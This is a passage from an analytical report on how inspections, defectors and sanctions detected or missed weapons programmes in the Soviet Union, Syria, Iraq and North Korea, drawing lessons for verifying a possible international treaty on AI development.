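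The two governments protested privately in March 1990. Over the next sixteen months, their leaders and officials raised the matter with the Soviet side up to fifteen times. President Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Western leaders had other business with him as the Soviet bloc fell apart, and Kelly writes that the upheaval limited how hard they could press.

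Gorbachev agreed to visits, but negotiators spent months settling the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the experts arrived in January 1991, their hosts at Obolensk cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's old institute said its milling machines were for grinding salt.

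Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and promised to end it. That year Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988, defected to the United States. He had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visitors. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that allowed visits to non-military sites at any time and was meant to lead to visits to military ones.

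British and American teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including a return visit to Obolensk. At the other three, they saw signs of past weapons work, including production halls built to withstand attack, chambers for testing airborne germs and space for filling weapons. The hosts classed adjoining buildings as separate sites, so the visitors could enter them only by giving up other sites on their list. The Russian defence ministry's own laboratories stayed closed to the visitors.

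Russia also insisted on return visits. In February 1994 its experts inspected two sites of the American drug company Pfizer, which consented only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Further talks stalled over access to military sites and the rules for visits. The Russian foreign minister sent a last letter in April 1996, and Washington did not reply. Kelly blames the failure of the talks on Russia's refusal to account for its programme and on a lack of sustained political attention on all sides. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

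Pasechnik and Alibek provided evidence that satellites could not, because they knew what the buildings were for. The visiting teams also used their information to decide where to go and which explanations to doubt. But each defector knew only part of the programme. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the highest-level decisions, and the military laboratories remained largely unknown.

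### Would inspectors have helped?

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft on July 25, 2001, and said no amendment could make it acceptable. Its chief negotiator explained the decision in a speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001).

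Mahley's main argument was that there were too many possible sites to inspect. Chemical weapons need particular ingredients, which a limited number of recognisable plants produce. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. States would declare an almost arbitrary selection of these, and inspectors would visit only some of the declared sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections would not give reliable answers, and that visits could expose trade secrets and defences against biological attack.

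Supporters of the draft wanted to make a government considering a secret programme less confident of hiding it, which was a more modest aim than certifying every laboratory. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when the convention was negotiated, appeared at the same congressional hearing as Mahley two weeks before the rejection. According to the hearing record, Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Leonard acknowledged the draft's flaws but thought the United States would be safer with it. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, pointed out that the United States was accusing other states of cheating while opposing a mechanism that could have investigated its accusations.

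The visits to Russia support both sides. Experts found incriminating equipment even where their hosts had time to prepare, but a defector had told them where to look, and they never reached the most important sites. Routine visits to declared laboratories would probably have missed much of the Soviet programme. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would have been more useful. Foreign doctors who examined the Sverdlovsk victims in 1979 might have disproved the meat story within weeks. The Soviet Union could have refused to admit them, but a refusal would have given other governments something definite to respond to.

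The draft might have failed even without American opposition. Some states wanted members of the protocol to abolish their separate export controls on biological technology, which the United States would not accept. The visits to Pfizer had also turned the American drug industry against inspections, and Kelly thinks this contributed to the rejection.

Governments are still arguing about verification. In September 2025, President Donald Trump proposed an AI-based system for checking compliance, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a break with decades of American reluctance. By August 2026, a working group had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of a report on strengthening the convention, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But every member has to accept the whole text, and American delegates were questioning references to legally binding verification.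 In a message to the group's last scheduled session, which opened on December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still has no means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### What inspectors achieved in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, which the biological treaty lacks. The convention combines a general ban with lists of chemicals and threshold quantities (MP-IDSA, 2024), so inspectors know which plants to check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs about 100 inspectors.

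Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and foreign ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, including undeclared research and traces of nerve agents that Syrian officials could not explain. A decade later, most of the issues they had raised were still unresolved.

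Syrian forces also continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government that October, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. No member of the OPCW has a veto, so a majority was able to set up a new investigation team in 2018. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The United States and its allies also bombed Syrian military sites in 2017 and 2018.

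Inspections in Syria removed most of a large chemical arsenal and showed who was responsible for later attacks, far more than anyone achieved in the Soviet case. But inspectors did not find everything, and Syria did not give a full account even after limited air strikes and the loss of its vote in the OPCW. Inspectors gained wider access only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then said that more than 100 further sites might be linked to the chemical weapons programme.

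### Research that needs few people

Like chemical production, training the largest AI models needs specialised equipment at a limited number of large sites. Some AI research is closer to biology. A small team with a modest number of chips can search for more efficient training methods in an office that may look like any other software company's. An agreement that banned such research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes in its draft treaty to halt superintelligence, would face Mahley's problem of too many possible sites.

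A small team also has fewer people who might expose it. If the Soviet programme employed an average of 20,000 people between 1975 and 1989, Pasechnik defected after about 280,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret team of 100 would work for about 2,800 years before someone came forward. The real figure for AI would probably be much lower, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel and many did not know the full purpose of their work. Still, a treaty that relied on informants would have to make it much easier and safer to come forward, for example by offering asylum and rewards.

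The parallel with biology is limited because someone must still run a better training method on enough chips to produce a powerful AI system. This gives inspectors a second chance to detect the project, but that chance shrinks as algorithms improve and the same result takes fewer chips.

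## Inspections and sanctions in Iraq

Efforts to detect weapons programmes in Iraq produced both kinds of error that a detection system can make, a missed violation and a false alarm. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, missed a large secret bomb programme. Between 1991 and 2003, inspectors with extraordinary powers found and dismantled most of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

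### The programme that inspectors missed

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and not to acquire nuclear weapons. It declared four facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Israel had bombed a reactor in 1981. Inspectors visited these facilities twice a year. The four facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

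Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha and elsewhere. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, and bomb designers usually want about 90%. Iraq mainly enriched uranium by sending charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. American scientists had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it for a cheaper one. Iraq was also developing centrifuges, which separate the atoms by spinning uranium gas.

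Baute (2004), the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, explained in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme went unnoticed for a decade because the agency's task was to verify what each state declared. In theory, the agency could demand a special inspection of undeclared sites. It almost never did, because a demand could set off a diplomatic crisis, according to Robert Kelley, a former deputy leader of the Iraq inspections, in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023).

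Others knew more about Iraq's nuclear programme than the inspectors did. Western intelligence services had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years, and European newspapers had reported on them. In January 1991 American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that was secretly producing uranium concentrate. Kelley writes that the United States knew about the uranium but the IAEA did not.

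Inspections were also too infrequent. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq tried to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraqi scientists could hope to finish before anyone noticed that the fuel was missing, but the Gulf War interrupted them.

### Inspections after the Gulf War

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council had banned most trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait, and it kept these sanctions in place until Iraq disarmed. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, while an IAEA team dealt with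 the nuclear programme.

Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, read any document and question anyone. Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality or equipment. UNSCOM at first thought the work might take only 90 days.

Iraq's first declarations left out its enrichment plants. When the first nuclear team arrived in May 1991, it found bombed buildings that Iraqi workers had stripped of equipment and strewn with debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied photographs of the buildings and helped identify the magnetic method of enriching uranium.

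Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Inspectors tracked the discs to a military camp, but guards kept them out for three days, and by the time they got in, the discs were gone. At another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Their colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred trucks loaded with enrichment equipment.

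On July 7, 1991, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted to working on three enrichment methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It took inspectors with full powers and good intelligence less than eight weeks to expose a programme that routine visits had missed for a decade.

In September a team raided two office buildings in Baghdad and seized documents on bomb design. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for several days, then let them leave with the papers. American intelligence had identified the buildings, and about 90% of the team were Americans, Kelley recalls. Western intelligence officers also briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they entered Iraq and questioned them after they left. This help led to some of the biggest discoveries, but it also made Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies more credible.

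The IAEA team destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. It removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material in February 1994. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

From August 1994, IAEA inspectors based permanently in Baghdad focused on making sure nobody restarted the nuclear programme. They arrived at factories without warning, tested rivers for traces of plutonium production and recorded the serial numbers of machine tools across the country. UN cameras monitored important sites between visits. By 1998, the nuclear team alone had carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews.

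In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former supervisor of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the earlier concealment and handed over many documents before he could reveal their contents. Baute notes that inspectors had already uncovered the broad outline of the nuclear programme, so the documents mainly added details about the centrifuges and the bomb design. The defection had more effect on the investigation of biological weapons, because Iraq now admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons, but this claim received far less attention.

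Iraq's relations with UNSCOM remained bad. In late 1997 a dispute kept IAEA inspectors out of the country for 23 days. The agency thought it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done prohibited nuclear work in that time, but it carried out more than 40 inspections to restore the basis for its monitoring (United Nations, *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities*, 1997). All the inspectors left on December 16, 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years.

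### When the programmes ended

After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Iraq's nuclear programme ended that year, and its ability to start another declined steadily afterwards. Some biological work lasted longer, but the group found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996.

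Saddam did want to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, with missiles and chemical weapons as his priorities, but he had no written plan. The clearest continuing violations involved missiles. Iraqi engineers had drawn up designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but none reached production.

### The false alarm

By 2002 the American intelligence agencies had few sources inside Iraq and no recent inspection reports to check them against. They nevertheless judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and three of the best-known claims were wrong.

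| Claim | What inspectors had reported by March 7, 2003 | What investigators later concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges | The tubes were probably for rockets | The tubes were for conventional rockets |
| Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger | The documents behind the claim were not authentic | There was no evidence that Iraq sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
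| Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons | Searches had found no evidence of them | The main source had lied |

The source for the claim about mobile laboratories was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that a CIA officer later described warning the agency's director, George Tenet, not to rely on Curveball, but that Tenet did not remember the warning. The Carnegie Endowment noted that two CIA analysts who questioned the defector's reliability lost their positions.

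The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed a lack of good information, poor analysis and a failure to admit how much rested on assumptions. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted evidence, but its task did not include judging how political leaders had used the agencies' reports.

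Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. According to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003), they carried out more than 350 inspections in two months, with unrestricted access, and found no banned weapons. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but that his staff needed more time. Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

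#### Why absence was hard to prove

Iraq had made its own case difficult to verify. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed weapons, equipment and records to keep inspectors from finding them. When it admitted this years later, inspectors dug in the desert for the remains but could not account for everything, so they could not tell whether a missing missile had been hidden or destroyed. Saddam also had reason to leave some doubt, because he feared that Iran would take advantage of a visibly disarmed Iraq.

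The inspectors' haste added to the uncertainty. In 1991 and 1992 they had blown up some buildings and equipment before studying them fully, because they feared their mission would soon end. Kelley reports that Iraqi officials later refused to answer some questions, saying the inspectors should have known what they were destroying.

No search of a whole country can completely rule out a hidden programme, but repeated searches can make one much less likely. In an invented example, analysts think there is a 60% chance that a programme exists, and a three-month search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a programme exists falls to 23%:

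0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.23

A second, independent search with the same result would lower it to about 6%. But analysts who assume that a government can hide anything will not change their estimate, however many searches find nothing. American analysts knew how much Iraq had concealed before 1991, and they tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign of deception. Missing the earlier violation thus made a later false alarm more likely.

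#### The cost of the war

Spagat (2024) estimated in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* that about 200,000 people died violently in Iraq in the 20 years after the invasion. The true figure could be somewhat lower or, "at a stretch", twice as high. Iraq's alleged weapons were the main public justification for the invasion, but mistaken intelligence about them was not the only reason for the war, and later decisions by many governments and armed groups contributed to the deaths.

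In March 2003, inspectors were working freely in Iraq and could have stayed to monitor it. Supporters of the war could point to Saddam's lasting ambitions and the weakening of sanctions, and to Libya, which gave up a secret nuclear programme in 2003 partly because its leaders feared they would be next. But these points don't show that Iraq was an immediate threat at the time of the invasion.

### What sanctions achieved and cost

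Sanctions limited Iraq's imports of weapons, technology and expertise. They also gave Saddam a reason to avoid restarting banned work, because being caught would have ruined his campaign to have them lifted. ElBaradei credited the combination of sanctions and inspections with disarming the country. Their effects are hard to separate because inspectors relied on the threat of continued sanctions, and sanctions made it harder for Iraq to replace what inspectors destroyed.

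This pressure weakened over time. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq earned more than $11 billion outside UN controls between the early 1990s and the invasion, mostly through trade deals with other governments. Iraq used front companies to buy banned goods, and its missile work sped up after the inspectors left in 1998.

Ordinary Iraqis suffered badly. The country had imported about 70% of its food, and wartime bombing had damaged its water, sewage and electricity systems. Health care funding fell by 90% during the 1990s, according to an Iraqi health ministry analysis cited in *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. From late 1996, the UN's Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Saddam's government had drawn out the negotiations over the programme, and it later took illegal payments from the contracts.

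The most influential figures on child deaths were false. They came from a 1999 survey by Unicef and the Iraqi government of 24,000 households in the centre and south of the country. The survey put deaths of children under five at 59 per 1,000 births in 1990, 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. Unicef said that 500,000 fewer children would have died in 1991–1998 if the decline in child mortality during the 1980s had continued.

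Three large surveys after the invasion found no such rise in child deaths. All three put the death rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, according to *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017). The paper concludes that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 survey to turn world opinion against sanctions. The evidence of tampering is indirect, but the government supplied the interviewers, and the later surveys agree closely with one another. Opponents of the war had used the false figures to warn of its dangers, and in 2010 Tony Blair, who took Britain into the invasion as prime minister, used them to argue that the invasion had saved children's lives.

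### The Additional Protocol

The discoveries of 1991 led the IAEA to change its ordinary inspections. In 1997 its members approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can add to its existing inspection agreement. A state that joins must report on other things as well as nuclear material, such as related research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, sometimes two hours if they are already on the site, and can take samples that reveal microscopic traces of uranium.

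Baute argues that these powers would have prevented Iraq from hiding most of its work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have been less certain to expose Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there. The protocol does not give inspectors the unlimited access they had in Iraq, and joining it is voluntary.

Even a country under the protocol can hold material that inspectors do not know about. The IAEA concluded in 2012 that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, but two years later some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul, Kelley reports. The amount was far too small for a bomb.

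### Missed violations and false alarms in AI

An AI treaty that sent inspectors only to declared data centres would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha. A government could run permitted work in one building and forbidden training in the next. Inspectors would need access to undeclared sites and information on where to look. An unexplained power supply could give them a lead, as it did at Tarmiya.

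Proving that a forbidden AI system no longer exists could be harder than proving that Iraq had destroyed its missiles. Inspectors can count chips and watch someone crush them, but a deleted file leaves no remains to dig up, and even if inspectors watch the deletion, another copy may exist elsewhere. If a state destroyed equipment or records without inspectors present, as Iraq did, it would increase the doubt.

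Waiting a few more months in 2003 carried little risk, because Iraq had no bomb programme and inspectors were in the country to watch for one. With an AI project close to breakout, governments might have to act while still in doubt. Let *p* be the chance that the suspected project is real, *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing a real violation. On average, acting does less harm than waiting if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, governments should act only if *p* is above 50%. If a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, so the 23% estimate in the earlier example would be enough.

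The evidence threshold also depends on what action governments are considering. Switching off a suspected data centre for a week while inspectors examine it does far less harm than a war, so governments could justify it on much weaker evidence.

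## North Korea's bomb and the limits of sanctions

Inspectors in North Korea, unlike those in Iraq before 1991, detected the country's violation early. In 1992, 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, they found evidence that it had lied about its plutonium. Diplomacy slowed the programme for most of the following decade, but nobody ended it, and North Korea now has dozens of nuclear warheads.

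### The samples that exposed a false declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. That May it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. Its main site, Yongbyon, had a small reactor and a large plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium, like highly enriched uranium, can form the core of a bomb. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs.

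Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces. Laboratories could date these samples because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241. Half of it changes in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how many years (*t*) have passed:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2<sup>*t*/14.3</sup> − 1

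The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, all the samples would have given the same age. Instead, they indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that supposedly came from it, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

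The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Sampling more waste might have settled the question, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the kind that usually store it. North Korea had camouflaged them with trees and other means, according to a UN account. IAEA officials had visited one of the buildings in September 1992 but had not sampled its underground level. When the IAEA asked to return, North Korean officials replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit, according to the IAEA director general's account.

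In February 1993 Hans Blix, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, demanded a special inspection, a power the agency had hardly ever used. North Korea refused, saying that the buildings he wanted inspected were military. On March 12 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American intelligence agencies came to believe that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

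### The 1994 crisis and the Agreed Framework

WISE International reported that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, 1993, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. North Korea still restricted inspections. In May 1994 its engineers began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. Inspectors could have measured selected rods to work out how long the fuel had been inside and whether an earlier load had been used to make plutonium. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the opportunity to set these rods aside would "be lost within days". The engineers kept unloading and mixed up the rods, which destroyed the evidence. Once reprocessed, the rods would yield enough plutonium for about five bombs.

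The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Its planners thought they could destroy the reactor but feared North Korea would respond by attacking the South. Oberdorfer (1997) reports in *The Two Koreas* that American commanders expected a war to kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days, not counting civilians.

Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to freeze the programme. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would shut down its reactor, stop building two larger ones and leave the fuel rods in storage under IAEA supervision. In return, an international consortium would build two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was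 running. North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until much of the construction was finished.

The freeze lasted eight years, and neither of the larger reactors ever operated. The CIA later estimated that together they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. No later sanction has had a comparable effect. Critics objected, however, that the deal rewarded a violation and left the original question unanswered.

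Each side had complaints about how the other carried out the deal. The power reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about enriching uranium. The Americans said the officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, and in December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors.

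### Leaving the treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The member must explain these events to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced it would leave the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments thought the three months had to start again. Treaty members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

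Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 allowed North Korea to keep what it had built as a member, including the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel rods. The IAEA reported that January that it had never been able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration of its nuclear material. The agency referred the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council took no action. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, but it attached no automatic penalty.

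North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by mid-2003. In 2005, during talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons, but the parties soon fell out over the terms and over American financial measures. On October 9, 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear device. The explosion was weak, with a force of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Five days later the Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions on the country, more than 13 years after the IAEA had first referred the case to the Council.

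### How the window closed

| Date | Material or weapons | Main risk of using force |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1993 | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs | Artillery attack on Seoul |
| Mid-1994 | Fuel rods with plutonium for about five more | Artillery attack on Seoul |
| Mid-2003 | Most or all of those rods reprocessed | The same, with much of the plutonium hidden |
| October 2006 | A tested device | Possible nuclear retaliation |
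| January 2026 | About 60 warheads | Nuclear attack on South Korea, Japan or perhaps the United States |

The best opportunity to stop the programme by force probably ended in 2003, three years before the test. Until then, most of the plutonium was in fuel rods in a storage pond that inspectors watched and aircraft could bomb. After reprocessing, the plutonium was a few dozen kilograms of metal, about two litres in volume, which North Korea could hide almost anywhere.

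Even before 2003, attacking North Korea would have put Seoul at risk. The city is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and its metropolitan area had around 20 million people. This gave North Korea a powerful deterrent before it had a bomb. Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president during the 1994 crisis, later said that he had opposed an American strike.

China had the most economic influence over North Korea, as its main supplier of food and fuel. It did not want its neighbour to have nuclear weapons, but it was more afraid that the North Korean government would collapse, which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer to China. It eventually voted for sanctions but did not cut off the supplies North Korea depended on. In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and was reluctant to fight a second war.

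After 2006, an attack that missed even one bomb could have led to the destruction of a city. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017, the last far more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and tested missiles that could probably reach the United States.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimated that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had material for at least 90. The equivalent estimate was 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to the Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Other figures vary widely. In August 2026 President Trump put the number at 57, while South Korea's defence minister said 80 to 120, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). The minister later said this range came from a private research institute. Outsiders mainly infer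 the size of the arsenal from how much plutonium and enriched uranium they think North Korea has produced, and uranium plants are hard to find.

### Sanctions without UN monitors

The Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The early ones covered major weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. In 2017 the Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and gave other countries until December 2019 to send North Korean workers home. North Korea's recorded exports fell by 86% in 2018, according to South Korea's trade promotion agency, but the government stayed in power and continued its weapons work.

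From 2009, a UN Panel of Experts investigated how states and companies broke these rules, and reported to the Council. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal after failing to get an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, and the panel closed on April 30. Russia had a direct interest in less scrutiny because it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. North Korea sent it at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million artillery shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.

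Those figures come from the panel's replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up in October 2024. It has published three reports, on military cooperation with Russia, cybercrime and overseas workers. The team can use its members' intelligence and publish without Russian consent, but it has no UN mandate. Some Council members appear to think it therefore has less authority than the old panel, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. By August 2026 the Council had failed to agree on a chair for its North Korea sanctions committee.

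The sanctions remain legally binding because the Council would have to vote to lift them, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that. Any new sanctions would need Russian and Chinese consent. The Council had tried to avoid this problem for Iran with a "snapback" procedure, which let old sanctions return without a vote that a permanent member could veto.

### How North Korea evades sanctions

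Smugglers often move oil and coal between ships at sea, so that no port records the delivery. By early 2019 the UN panel had found "a massive increase" in these transfers and said they made the latest sanctions ineffective, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*. Crews also falsify the radio signals that broadcast a ship's identity and position. Some ships sail without a flag or under a false one, and front companies arrange arms shipments, according to Lloyd's List's coverage of the MSMT's first report. Four Russian-flagged cargo ships made at least 64 voyages between North Korea and Russia's Pacific ports from September 2023.

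South Korea's intelligence service estimated that North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025 and imported more than seven times its permitted amount of refined oil, a lawmaker said in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). Researchers counted 3,756 sightings of large ships in 2025 satellite images of five North Korean ports, up from 783 in 2019 (DZRH's *North Koreas sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*). Their count includes ships carrying other cargo, so it does not measure coal exports directly.

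Workers abroad are another source of money. Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, according to the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). They earned the government an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The range is wide because the team has no right to inspect workplaces in China or Russia. Russia disguises some of the workers as students.

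North Korea now makes much more from theft. Its hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to American government figures in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group two days later (ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026)).

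Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Investigators could follow it on public ledgers but could freeze only certain assets, mainly tokens that their issuers can block. Issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion, but the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. North Korea would need 16 years to earn that much from coal at its 2025 rate of exports, assuming a price of $100 a ton.

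Recovering the money takes longer than freezing it. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department had court permission by mid-November to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Binance had recovered $28 million by early December, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

### How often sanctions work

North Korea is one of the hardest cases, so it alone is weak evidence about sanctions in general. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known study of sanctions, examined 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and counted 34% of its observations as successes. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30% of the time when governments sought a major change of policy.

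The researchers gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target met the demands and one for how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case would just qualify if the target met most of the demands (3) and sanctions contributed substantially (3). If the target gave in completely (4) but sanctions contributed little (2), the case would score 8 and not count as a success.

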